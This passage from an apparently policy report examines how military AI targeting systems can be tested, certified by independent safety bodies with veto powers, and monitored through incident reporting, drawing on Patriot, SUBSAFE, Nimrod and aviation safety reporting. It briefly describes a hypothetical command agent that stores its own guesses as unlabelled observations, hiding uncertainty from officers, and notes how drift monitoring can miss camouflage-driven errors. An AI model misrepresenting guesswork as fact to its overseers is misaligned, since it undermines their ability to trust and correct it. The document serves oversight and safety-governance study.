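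Writing out a safety case exposes missing evidence. A safety case for Patriot would have shown that the assumption that operators would catch misclassifications was a claim without evidence. But a team that wants approval can write a confident case for an unsafe aircraft, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, so the method depends on how well people challenge the argument.

### Limits, logs and retests in service

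Some failures will get past every test, so commanders also need to limit the damage. A munition that searches two square kilometres for ten minutes will encounter fewer unexpected situations than one that searches 200 square kilometres for six hours, and someone can check the smaller area shortly before launch. Limits on time and area help even when nobody foresaw the failure. They don't protect a civilian lorry inside the permitted area, and they may fail if the enemy jams the munition's navigation. The code that enforces a boundary is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, while the software that recognises targets is much harder to verify.

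Logs record what the sensors picked up, which version of the model was running and what the operator did. Investigators can use them to reconstruct a mistake and turn it into a new test, though logs don't prevent the mistake itself. The Defense Science Board often lacked enough data to establish exactly what had gone wrong with Patriot. A munition destroys its own log on impact, so investigators have only the data it transmitted beforehand.

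Analysts look for drift by comparing the system's current behaviour with its behaviour in testing. If the recogniser labelled 2% of vehicles as launchers on the test range and labels 9% at the front, either the enemy has brought up many more launchers or something is wrong. This monitoring picks up changes that show in the inputs or outputs. It can miss new camouflage that makes the recogniser mislabel vehicles with high confidence while the share it labels as launchers stays about the same, especially if nobody inspects the wreckage afterwards.

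An army should also write down in advance what will trigger a retest. For the munition, the list could include a retrained model, a new camera, a move to different terrain, a new enemy countermeasure, an alarm from the drift monitoring and a fixed expiry date. Strictly speaking, the 3,000 clean trials don't count for a retrained model, since they tested a different one, and flying 3,000 more every week is impractical. A cheaper method is to run the old and new models on recorded scenes and save live trials for the scenes they label differently. Small comparisons can mislead here as well. *Physical AI* notes that a rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% over 20 trials may be chance.

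Retest triggers work only if someone notices the change, and changes in AI agents can be particularly hard to notice. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships from one watch to the next. It stores its own guesses alongside real observations without labelling them, and these memories affect what it does later. The software version never changes, so no update triggers a retest, and the officer coming on watch cannot tell how much of the picture is guesswork. Richard and colleagues would give test evidence an expiry condition and make a named person responsible for any remaining uncertainty. That seems sensible for the munition too, because an expiry date still applies if every alarm fails.

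### The numbers that armies publish

Failure rates from recent military tests are hard to find in public. Armies and manufacturers have more reason to publicise successes than failures. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a 2025 report from Army Recognition, a defence news site, that gave Russia's Lancet drone a hit rate of 77.7% in more than 2,800 launches against Ukrainian artillery. Even if the figure is right, it does not show how many Lancets hit the wrong kind of object, how often a person had picked the target, or how well the drone would work elsewhere. An official needs that information to decide whether the drone is safe to field.

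The public evidence on AI agents concerns test methods rather than results. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options, and promised "rigorous testing". Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents. One is that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. Because an agent works in many steps, a small early difference can lead to a completely different plan. Two staffs that give the same system the same problem may therefore get different answers.

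This review covered documents mostly written before anyone fielded such agents, and it included no experiments. It gives good reasons to doubt broad claims of safety, but doesn't estimate how often agents fail. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, for example that an agent stays within a bounded mission or that its answers vary by a measured amount. The Pentagon's operational test office has issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024).

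### Could states share a standard without sharing secrets?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues believe that states could agree on how to test AI weapons, including performance benchmarks and thresholds for how far performance may fall in unfamiliar conditions. Each government would then test its own weapons with its own staff. The standard might require 3,000 independent trials, a fifth of them in terrain that the developers had never seen, and a retest after every retraining. None of this would reveal what a munition can recognise or how far it can fly.

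Most of what must stay secret is in the details of the tests. If the standard named the types of camouflage that a recogniser must handle, an enemy would use another type, and a developer could train only for those listed. So the shared standard would have to stay fairly general and let each state choose its own secret test conditions. But then a pass in one state might mean much less than a pass in another, and rivals could not check either. Marijan suggests some modest steps, such as setting up working groups to agree on common measures of reliability, or inviting foreign experts to watch a demonstration of a defensive system. A demonstration would prove little about failure rates, because the host chooses the conditions.

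A shared standard looks more useful for improving each army's own testing than for reassuring its enemies. Better testing is still worth having, because an army that tests badly endangers its own troops. The standard could also help allies who buy from one another, and buyers have shown some interest in the information it would produce.

*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports on five regional consultations that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran in 2025. Participants played officials who had two months to buy three AI systems, and they voted for three of ten possible assurance measures for each one.

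| System | Measures that drew the most support |
|---|---|
| Electronic warfare | Information from before deployment; control of maintenance; consistent reliability |
| Surveillance swarm | Consistent reliability; regular performance reviews; information from before deployment |
| Decision-support software | Regular legal reviews; information from before deployment; consistent reliability |

The information includes training data, test methods and laboratory history, and disclosing it drew strong support for all three systems. Some participants worried that foreign suppliers had trained their systems on data that did not reflect local conditions. Buyers therefore face the netting problem too, because a government cannot judge how much its terrain differs from the test range if the supplier will not describe it.

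Independent third-party review consistently received few votes, partly because participants worried about confidentiality. Support was especially low in West Asia and the Middle East, while participants from Europe and North America were more open to it. The votes are indicative and do not represent official positions, and with only three choices, a low score does not necessarily mean opposition. Participants suggested vetting the reviewers or having another government body or parliament do the review.

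Their preferences fit a common method that each state applies by itself. But many of those who wanted full control of maintenance also said they lacked the people and skills to maintain advanced systems. A ministry in that position would probably also struggle to run 3,000 independent trials and end up relying on the seller's test report.

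## Have independent safety bodies worked inside armed forces?

The officials who judge whether a military system is safe often work for the organisation that wants to use it. After disasters, the US Navy and the British armed forces addressed this problem by giving safety officials the power to stop a programme. The Navy set up SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, in 1963, and Britain set up its Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in 2010. Both were designed with physical faults such as leaking pipes in mind, not AI, but they have run long enough to have a track record.

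### Thresher and SUBSAFE

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarine, sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States. All 129 people aboard died. The Navy never established the exact cause. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress by the officer then in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, gives the Navy's best guess, which is that a pipe joint failed and the engine room flooded. Salt water would then have short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor would have shut down, and ice would have blocked the air pipes meant to empty the ballast tanks and bring the submarine up.

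Thresher had about 3,000 joints of this type exposed to full sea pressure. During its last refit, inspectors checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique. The Navy had allowed the checks on condition that they did not delay the submarine. The inspectors found that 14% of the joints they checked were substandard. If the rest were similar, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 bad joints.

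SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can surface if water gets in. Engineers list every part that matters for this in "boundary books", and the rules apply to those parts. This narrow scope makes the rules enforceable, because a shipyard worker can look up whether a valve is covered. It also leaves out other dangers, such as the 1988 fire aboard USS Bonefish. Separate programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

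The Navy divides authority over each submarine among three offices. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and construction. A separate technical authority writes the safety requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. A safety and quality office checks compliance. Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official with representatives of the other two offices present. Any of the three offices can halt the process until a problem is resolved.

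That evidence must be records made when the work was done, such as weld forms and pressure-test results, signed by the person responsible. Without these records the Navy will not certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Admiral Sullivan told Congress. Auditors check a sample of the records and the installed equipment when a shipyard finishes a new submarine or a major refit. They also audit the shipyards, the fleet and Navy headquarters. Anyone who later opens up a certified system must document the work and restore the certification. A submarine that misses required inspections may lose permission to dive.

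NASA (2002) studied the Navy's SUBSAFE programme as a possible model for human spaceflight. It found that programme managers could not trade safety requirements against cost, and that a simple rule, "no certification, no submarine", kept the programme fairly immune to budget pressure. However, in 2002 a single admiral headed both the organisation that bought new submarines and the directorate that contained the safety office. SUBSAFE's independence came from the right to refuse certification, which the Navy had written into its procedures, rather than from much separation between the people involved.

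### Did SUBSAFE prevent sinkings?

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had not certified Scorpion under SUBSAFE, and Admiral Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause the programme would not have addressed. As of 2003, the Navy had never lost a certified submarine.

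Luck is a poor explanation for this. At the old rate the Navy would have expected about 13 losses in 40 years, and if losses occur independently, the chance of having one or none would have been about 1 in 40,000. But submarine design, navigation and training also improved. If those improvements had halved the rate and SUBSAFE had contributed nothing, the chance would still have been only 1%. If they had cut the rate by three-quarters, it would have been 15%. The loss figures are hard to explain without a large improvement in safety, but they are not enough to determine how much of it came from SUBSAFE.

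The independent safety office also cannot take credit for the whole period, because the Navy created it only in 1985, 22 years after audits and certification began. The new office's auditors soon found faults in certified systems, and senior reviewers concluded that past success had made people complacent. Staff had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy tightened the programme without first losing another submarine. This is probably better evidence for independent auditing than the count of sinkings, since the auditors found a decline that the count had not revealed.

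### How the Nimrod's safety case failed

The Nimrod was a British patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force also used for surveillance over Afghanistan. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto an exposed hot pipe in Nimrod XV230 and started a fire in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry, was mostly about the organisations that had allowed the accident to happen, although Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, later described the cause as purely technical in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

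The Nimrod had a safety case, finished 18 months before the fire. BAE Systems, the contractor, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team drew it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. According to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case failed mainly because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. They therefore treated the analysis as a way to document its safety rather than to look for dangers.

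BAE left hazards in the analysis marked "Open" or "Unclassified", many with only a vague note that further work was needed. At handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that the job was finished, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained, according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. This reassured the project team and QinetiQ. Under SUBSAFE's rules, an auditor would have asked for the evidence on each hazard, and an unfinished entry would have been a reason to withhold certification.

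In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a 1998 defence review. The ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. Over the same period the ministry abolished the post of chief engineer of the Royal Air Force, ended full airworthiness audits and closed its Inspectorate of Flight Safety. One former senior officer recalled that ambitious officers needed to master airworthiness in the late 1990s and their budgets by 2004.

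Responsibility for safety became hard to trace, and much of it fell on the leader of the Nimrod project team. He oversaw the safety case while also having to deliver savings, reorganise his team, support two wars and keep old aircraft flying because their replacements were late. The ministry had removed a level of senior airworthiness oversight above him, and he told the inquiry he had felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave accepted that these conditions partly explained the team leader's failures but still criticised him by name, along with two former chiefs of defence logistics.

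In 1998 a review team from the flight safety inspectorate warned the ministry that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its flying with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. Officials dismissed the team's report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The inspectors were right about the trend, but they had no power to make anyone act.

### What the Military Aviation Authority changed

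Ministers accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* statement (2009). The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) opened in April 2010 under a three-star officer, who reported to the ministry's top civil servant rather than to the head of the air force. The MAA writes the rules on military air safety, sets design standards, audits compliance and can order immediate action on an aircraft, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. Engineers responsible for airworthiness can contact it without going through their commanders. Named officers called duty holders are personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate.

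Contrary to what Haddon-Cave had wanted, ministers let the army, navy and air force keep the authority to release their own aircraft into service, and made the MAA compete for its budget in the usual way. Two years after it opened, the MAA had never had a full staff.

The MAA has a good reputation among the people it regulates. The MAA External Audit Panel (2017), which included civilian regulators and officials from the French and German military authorities, called it "largely effective", and everyone the panel interviewed said the MAA had improved safety culture. But some units had come to rely on the MAA to catch problems they should have found themselves. The MAA's database also did not yet show problems with two aircraft, the Sentry and the Tutor, that its staff had known about for about six months. The panel spent a week on the audit, at the invitation of the MAA's director, and relied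 largely on interviews, so its findings are better evidence of how people regarded the MAA than of how many accidents it prevented.

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) is now part of the Defence Safety Authority (DSA), which regulates safety across the British armed forces. The *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) describes the MAA using its strongest power, a notice that halted all crewed flying at one unit. The report rates safety assurance in the air force as "moderate", one level above the army and navy. This fits the idea that a strong aviation regulator helps, but the DSA awards the ratings itself, and the office that makes nautical charts also received a "moderate".

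The MAA has clearly changed who can stop an unsafe aircraft, but nobody can say how many lives this has saved. The Defence Safety Authority counted two safety-related deaths of service personnel in 2025–26, slightly fewer than in each of the previous two years, but this figure covers all the armed forces and is not adjusted for how much they flew. Crashes like XV230's are also too rare to show a change quickly. If one happened every ten years on average, there would be a 37% chance of going ten years without one even if nothing had improved. The Royal Air Force also retired this version of the Nimrod the day before the MAA opened, so the original danger was gone before the regulator started work.

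### The power to stop a programme

Thresher's managers had to keep to a schedule, and the Nimrod team had to deliver savings. After both disasters, reformers gave a veto to someone who did not have to meet those targets. The veto seems to matter more than independence alone. Inspectors were independent enough to warn about the Nimrod in 1998, and QinetiQ was supposed to be an independent adviser, but neither stopped the aircraft from flying.

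A separate safety organisation can also fail. NASA had one in December 2002, when it published its study of SUBSAFE and suggested adopting the Navy's approach to checking compliance. Six weeks later, NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts.

Supporters of faster fielding have a serious objection to such vetoes. A safety official may lose their career for approving a bad system but is unlikely to suffer for delaying a good one, even if soldiers die for lack of it. Safety rules also take time to follow, and the MAA's first full set of regulations created what auditors called a "bow wave" of work. Both programmes therefore allow exceptions. The Navy's technical authority can waive a requirement if it judges the risk acceptable, and British rules let commanders take aircraft beyond their normal limits when operations require it. Someone must still take responsibility for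 each exception, and a programme manager who is running late cannot grant one alone.

### How well would this work for AI?

A sound weld usually stays sound for years, so the Navy can rely on old records until someone disturbs the part, but the imaginary munition's target recogniser might change every month. An authority could partly address this by applying SUBSAFE's rule for reopening a certified system, treating each retraining as work inside the boundary and suspending the certificate until testers had checked the new version. After a pipe repair, however, inspectors know which joints the workers touched, whereas retraining can change numbers throughout a model, so inspectors can't assume that any part is unchanged. Scheduled inspections, which the Navy uses to catch corrosion and wear, would catch drift in the recogniser only if they tested it on fresh data from the field.

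The Navy also has specifications for parts such as pipe joints, based on experience with generations of submarines, so a record that a part meets them is strong evidence that it will hold. No comparable specification exists for a target recogniser. A complete file of training records and signatures would prove that engineers had followed the agreed steps, but not that those steps produce a model that can tell a launcher from a lorry in a war. An AI safety authority would therefore have to judge the quality of tests, which leaves more room for argument and pressure than checking a weld record does.

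The people at risk also differ. Submarine designers and senior managers routinely go to sea on the first trials of the vessels they built. Military pilots want safe aircraft, and their commanders listen to them. A targeting system's mistakes may instead kill foreign civilians, who have no influence in the ministry. SUBSAFE and the MAA show that armed forces will accept a veto to protect their own people, but provide much less evidence that a veto would survive if it mainly protected others.

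### Who could hold the veto?

In Britain the obvious candidate to regulate AI in weapons is the Defence Safety Authority. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026) allows it to write regulations where the law leaves a gap or where a senior committee decides that a high-risk activity needs more regulation. If the armed services object, the dispute goes to the ministry's top civil servant and possibly to ministers. The authority already has a regulator for munitions and one for aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority. It could require an independent check before any new version of a model goes into a weapon.

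But its remit is health, safety and environmental protection. That clearly covers a munition that explodes in its crate, but it may not cover one that hits the wrong vehicle without malfunctioning. Ministers would probably have to extend the remit explicitly and say whether it includes software that only recommends targets.

The authority would also struggle to find the staff. Its 2026 report called the shortage of qualified people the most significant constraint on improving safety, even in established fields such as engineering. Its head warned in the Defence Safety Authority (2022) report that commercial employers were competing for the same people, and AI companies can pay far more than a ministry. The 2017 audit found that military staff at the MAA moved on after 15 months to two years, which leaves little time to learn how a complicated system fails. The authority also has trouble getting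 its existing orders carried out, as shown by the rise in its open enforcement actions from 35 to 44 in 2025–26.

The United States has several bodies that partly qualify as independent safety bodies. The Navy's Weapons System Explosives Safety Review Board certifies weapons and works with a panel that reviews software safety, as NASA noted. Extending its work to target recognition would build on a process that weapons programmes already have to pass. However, the board belongs to one service and has traditionally dealt with weapons that go off by accident. The Pentagon's operational test office covers all the services and knows more about realistic testing, but it reports on weapons rather than deciding whether they may enter service. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 can refuse approval, but one of the three officials who approve fielding also oversees buying, and a weapon need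 not return to them after ordinary retraining.

Whichever body held the veto would need access to the model, its test data and a record of every update. The Navy gets comparable access by writing SUBSAFE's requirements into shipbuilding contracts and assigning government supervisors to its contractors. A shipyard that builds only submarines has little choice but to accept these terms, but a company that sells the same language model to millions of civilian customers can refuse more easily. It may also update the model without regard to any one customer's certificate. The body could still require the armed forces to use a fixed version until it had approved the next one. This would delay some improvements, but the body would have examined the version in use.

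## How can failures and uncertainty be reported inside a military and to the public?

A safety authority can use its veto only if it finds out about problems. The operators who see a system go wrong may not recognise the failure, or may have reasons to keep quiet. Reporting has to help operators know when to distrust the system they are using, and inform the safety organisation of failures and near misses. It also has to give legislators and the public enough information to judge whether the armed forces are controlling these systems, without revealing details that would help an enemy.

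### What operators need to know

Suppose the munition's recogniser runs on a server and shows an officer a vehicle labelled "launcher, 95%". The officer will probably read this as a 95% chance that the vehicle is a launcher. That reading is correct only if engineers have calibrated the score, which means checking that about 95 of every 100 vehicles with that score are launchers.

Even a calibrated score can mislead when conditions change. Suppose half the vehicles in the calibration test were launchers, so a picture that scored 95% raised the odds of a launcher from even to 19 to 1. If only one vehicle in 100 at the front is a launcher, the officer should start from odds of 1 to 99. The same picture still multiplies the odds by 19, which gives 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16%. About five in six vehicles scored at 95% would then be something else, even though the recogniser is no worse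 at telling launchers from lorries.

A more useful display would show the officer that about one in six alerts like this one turns out to be a launcher. It would also show that nobody has tested the recogniser on vehicles under netting, that it tends to confuse launchers with fuel lorries seen from directly above, and that the picture is 40 minutes old. The officer could then ask for a newer picture from another angle.

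None of this requires the officer to understand the model's inner workings. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) discusses Wood's view that commanders mainly need to know when a system will and won't work correctly. Wood worries that explanations could make people less careful by leading them to think an explainable system makes fewer mistakes. Marijan replies that investigators still need some explanation afterwards to establish whether the machine malfunctioned or a person made a bad decision.

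Explanations can also fail when operators most need them. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) write that explanations of what an object detector has recognised often get worse when the data change. Both work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre.

Directive 3000.09 requires training on a weapon's limitations, as well as an interface that trained operators can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). But the directive covers weapons, so these rules would not apply to a server that recommends targets.

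### Do people listen to warnings?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them beforehand that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

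| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their choice about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before hearing from the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Making the robot more humanlike had little effect on how often people deferred to it. In the online experiment, people still changed their identifications in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. They deferred more when they thought the robot was intelligent and when they had been unsure of their own answer.

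The task was hard, and online participants rated the robot as better at it than themselves. If they had been right, deferring to it would often have been sensible. They were wrong, but they had little chance to find out because nobody told them whether their answers were correct. An officer who approves strikes but never learns what they hit is in much the same position.

The participants were university students and online volunteers, and the task was deliberately unlike real targeting, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often soldiers would defer. The experiments show that people can still defer most of the time after hearing a general warning, but not how much the warning helped, because every group received it.

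Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. Thinking first is unlikely to be enough, because Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before they received the robot's advice, and most of them still changed it. Specific warnings, such as "not tested on vehicles under netting", may work better than general ones, but an army should test them on its own operators before relying on them.

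Newer evidence suggests that whether people defer to a machine depends on the question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly, but people's explanations of why they agreed with advice are weak evidence of what influenced them. An officer might well reject a machine's moral advice about a strike but accept its identification of the vehicle as a launcher. Targeting systems mostly identify objects, which is closer to what Holbrook tested.

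Withdrawing a bad system may not undo its effects on the people who used it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it, and in one experiment the errors did not decline as they carried on alone. If an army withdraws a recogniser that mistakes fuel lorries for launchers, it should therefore also tell the officers who used it about that mistake and retrain them.

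### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

When an officer notices that the recogniser has mislabelled a fuel lorry and cancels the strike, every other unit that uses the recogniser needs to know. Civil aviation had a similar problem in 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's pilots.

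The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by paying for the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It realised that pilots would not confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA, which has no power to punish them, to run the system. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what has happened to reports since it opened in 1976:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved describes what went wrong.
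2. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the part with the reporter's name as proof of filing, removes identifying details and destroys the original.
4. If the danger looks serious, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. It also puts selected reports in a public database.

The FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if the violation was accidental, they reported it within 10 days, and they had no other violation on record for the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal incompetence.

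NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the system's usual volume at more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the early days. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports in total and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but some recipients clearly have. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted marking that was hard to identify in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts gave conflicting information about a holding pattern and set a date for correcting them. NASA also credits the system with contributing considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unnecessary activities at critical stages of a flight. This is NASA's account of its own programme, and NASA concedes that nobody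 can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. Still, the small fixes are easy to trace, and a military would benefit from similar ones.

The reports are much less useful for measuring how often something goes wrong. If officers report 5% of a recogniser's mistakes one year and 10% the next, the number of reports will double even if the recogniser has not changed. For this reason, the FAA advises against using the database to study trends, and adds that most reports are unverified. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that sample surveys can measure rates because researchers choose whom to ask instead of waiting for volunteers. An army could similarly pick 500 of a system's recommendations at random each month and check them against later evidence.

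Reports also take work to read properly. In an older article from InvestigateWest, a US news organisation, the system's director at NASA said that staff fully processed only 20% of the reports and that funding had been flat since 1997.

### Could a military copy this?

Armies could send reports to someone who neither commands the reporter nor wants the system fielded. NASA's *ASRS*, an earlier paper on confidential reporting, warns that organisations running their own schemes may suppress information that makes them look bad. Internal reports also tend to stay inside the organisation, as United's did, or fail to reach the people who need them, as the US Army's test results on Patriot did.

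Anonymity would be harder to protect. If only three units use a recogniser, the date and terrain may be enough to identify the officer. Removing more detail makes the report less useful. The FAA's database left out the make and model of aircraft until 1995, and engineers would learn very little from a military database that left out the version of the AI model. Analysts would probably need security clearances, and they would have to keep full technical details in a classified file and send other units a simpler warning.

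The American scheme would also cover only near misses. It does not protect people involved in accidents, and the FAA's *Business Rules* exclude reports of criminal offences. An officer whose strike had killed a bus full of civilians would need a different channel to report it.

After a serious aircraft accident, the US armed forces usually run two investigations. Safety investigators look only for ways to prevent another accident. They can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use that testimony to discipline anyone. A separate legal investigation gathers its own evidence, which commanders can use for discipline and the public can usually see. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court let the Air Force refuse to give confidential witness statements to companies that had made a pilot's ejection equipment. Confidentiality encourages candour, but it also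 keeps some of the frankest evidence from bereaved families.

A mistaken AI strike could also have two investigations. One would examine why the recogniser mislabelled the bus and why the officer believed the label, and the other would determine whether anyone broke the law. The promise of confidentiality would be harder to defend than after a crash, because the victims would be outsiders with good reason to suspect a cover-up. Confidentiality would be tolerable only if the legal investigators could still question the same witnesses and obtain the same logs themselves.

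Congress has considered a reporting system for military AI. The Senate committee's June draft of the defence bill included a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, Liang reports. A House subcommittee proposed a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development to operation, according to MeriTalk. The law firm Wiley says in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026) that the House version included protected disclosures but left other details vague. Neither proposal was law by 8 December. Protecting people who disclose problems matters most, because without it they would probably report mainly the failures that were too obvious to hide.

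### Making contractors report

Companies often learn about a fault before their military customers do, particularly if they sell the same model to several buyers. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, Schoemaker (2024), a US Air Force major, proposes that government contracts should require companies to report AI incidents. The Pentagon already requires its suppliers to report any cybersecurity compromise that affects their systems, the data on them or their ability to fulfil the contract. Schoemaker argues that such rules have increased reporting because companies want to win contracts.

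The reason to do the same with AI is that many systems share training data, software and pretrained models. If a navy's ship recogniser fails because of a flaw in a pretrained model, an army's launcher recogniser built on the same model may have that flaw too. Schoemaker therefore proposes contracts that let agencies share the reports with one another.

AI incidents are harder to define than cyber incidents. A cyber incident usually involves an attacker, while an AI system can cause harm when it is working as intended. A contract that required a report of every wrong label would overwhelm the customer with reports, and one that required reports only of "serious" failures would let the company decide what was serious. A better contract would list specific triggers, such as any mistake that led to an attack, any error rate above the figure in the safety case, and any fault that another customer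 found in the same model.

A company also has a reason to stay silent if reporting a failure could lose it the next contract. Rewards for whistleblowers may reveal some hidden failures, but the customer also needs to be able to check for itself. Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest that companies could keep their methods secret from competitors while letting trusted government experts audit them under strict contracts.

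### What Congress hears

US law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about autonomous weapons in three situations.

| When | What the committees must receive |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days of a change to Directive 3000.09 | A briefing on what changed and why |
| Within 30 days of a waiver of senior review | The reasons, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last |
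| Every year until the end of 2029 | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, rejected, excused from review or are still reviewing |

*Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a section of the 2025 defence act, requires the yearly lists. Congress added the notice of waivers a year later in *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, which also extended the lists to cover legal reviews. The list of rejected weapons may be the most informative, since it could show whether the three officials ever refuse approval.

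The yearly report must be unclassified, which DefenseScoop (2024) called notable for public transparency. But the Pentagon may put details in a classified annex, and a report to a committee is not automatically public. The first report was due by the end of 2025. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

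Even a complete report would contain little information about safety. The law does not require error rates, test results or the number of failures in service, so the report would give only the munition's name and date of approval. It would not list the server that recommends targets. Policy can also be secret. For example, the president's June 2026 memorandum calls for a classified annex (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

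Congress's auditors can fill some of these gaps. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a review of Pentagon AI projects, including some for recognising targets and detecting camouflaged ones. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), officials told the auditors that projects did not always follow the department's guidelines closely. None of the three reporting duties would have revealed these lapses.

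### How much should the public know?

The best argument for secrecy is that describing a weapon's failures can show an enemy how to defeat it. If the Pentagon published that the munition fails in 20% of encounters with netting, the enemy would buy netting to defend against it. Marijan adds that details of how a system works could help someone poison its training data or interfere with its operation. Even allies may be reluctant to share such details, and she thinks full audits by outsiders are unlikely.

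But secrecy makes it hard for a government to defend itself against criticism. Israel has said that it does not let AI choose targets without human involvement, but it has revealed little about how its targeting systems work, and Marijan notes that its assurances have not satisfied critics. If the assurances are true, Israel cannot prove it while it keeps the systems secret. Disclosure would also let experts from other safety-critical fields point out mistakes, and let voters hold a government to account for weapons they would not otherwise know exist.

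Much of this disagreement goes away once the two sides discuss particular facts. The conditions in which a recogniser fails should usually stay secret. An enemy would learn very little from the number of weapons that officials approved, rejected or excused from review, and the Pentagon could publish it every year. The timing of a waiver is more sensitive, because a sudden claim of "urgent military need" might reveal a coming operation, but that justifies a delay of perhaps a year rather than permanent secrecy. Auditors with security clearances could check the secret error rates and say publicly whether each system had met the standard in its safety case.

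However, publishing the number of incident reports could backfire. A unit with 200 reports may be more honest than a unit with none, but if legislators treated the total as a measure of danger, commanders would have a reason to discourage reporting. Reports of air safety incidents have risen about 25-fold since the 1970s, and people don't take this to mean that flying has become 25 times more dangerous. Congress should instead ask for error rates from random checks and a list of problems the Pentagon has fixed because someone reported them.

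## Can rival states warn each other of risks without giving away secrets?

Rival states have reason to warn each other of some risks, because a malfunction on either side could start a war that neither wants. But armed forces that keep a weapon's error rates from their own voters will not share them with an enemy. States usually rely on confidence-building measures, which reduce misunderstanding between them without limiting arms. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes measures about capabilities, such as exchanges of data, from measures about behaviour, such as crisis hotlines and regular talks.

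### Why an apology is not enough

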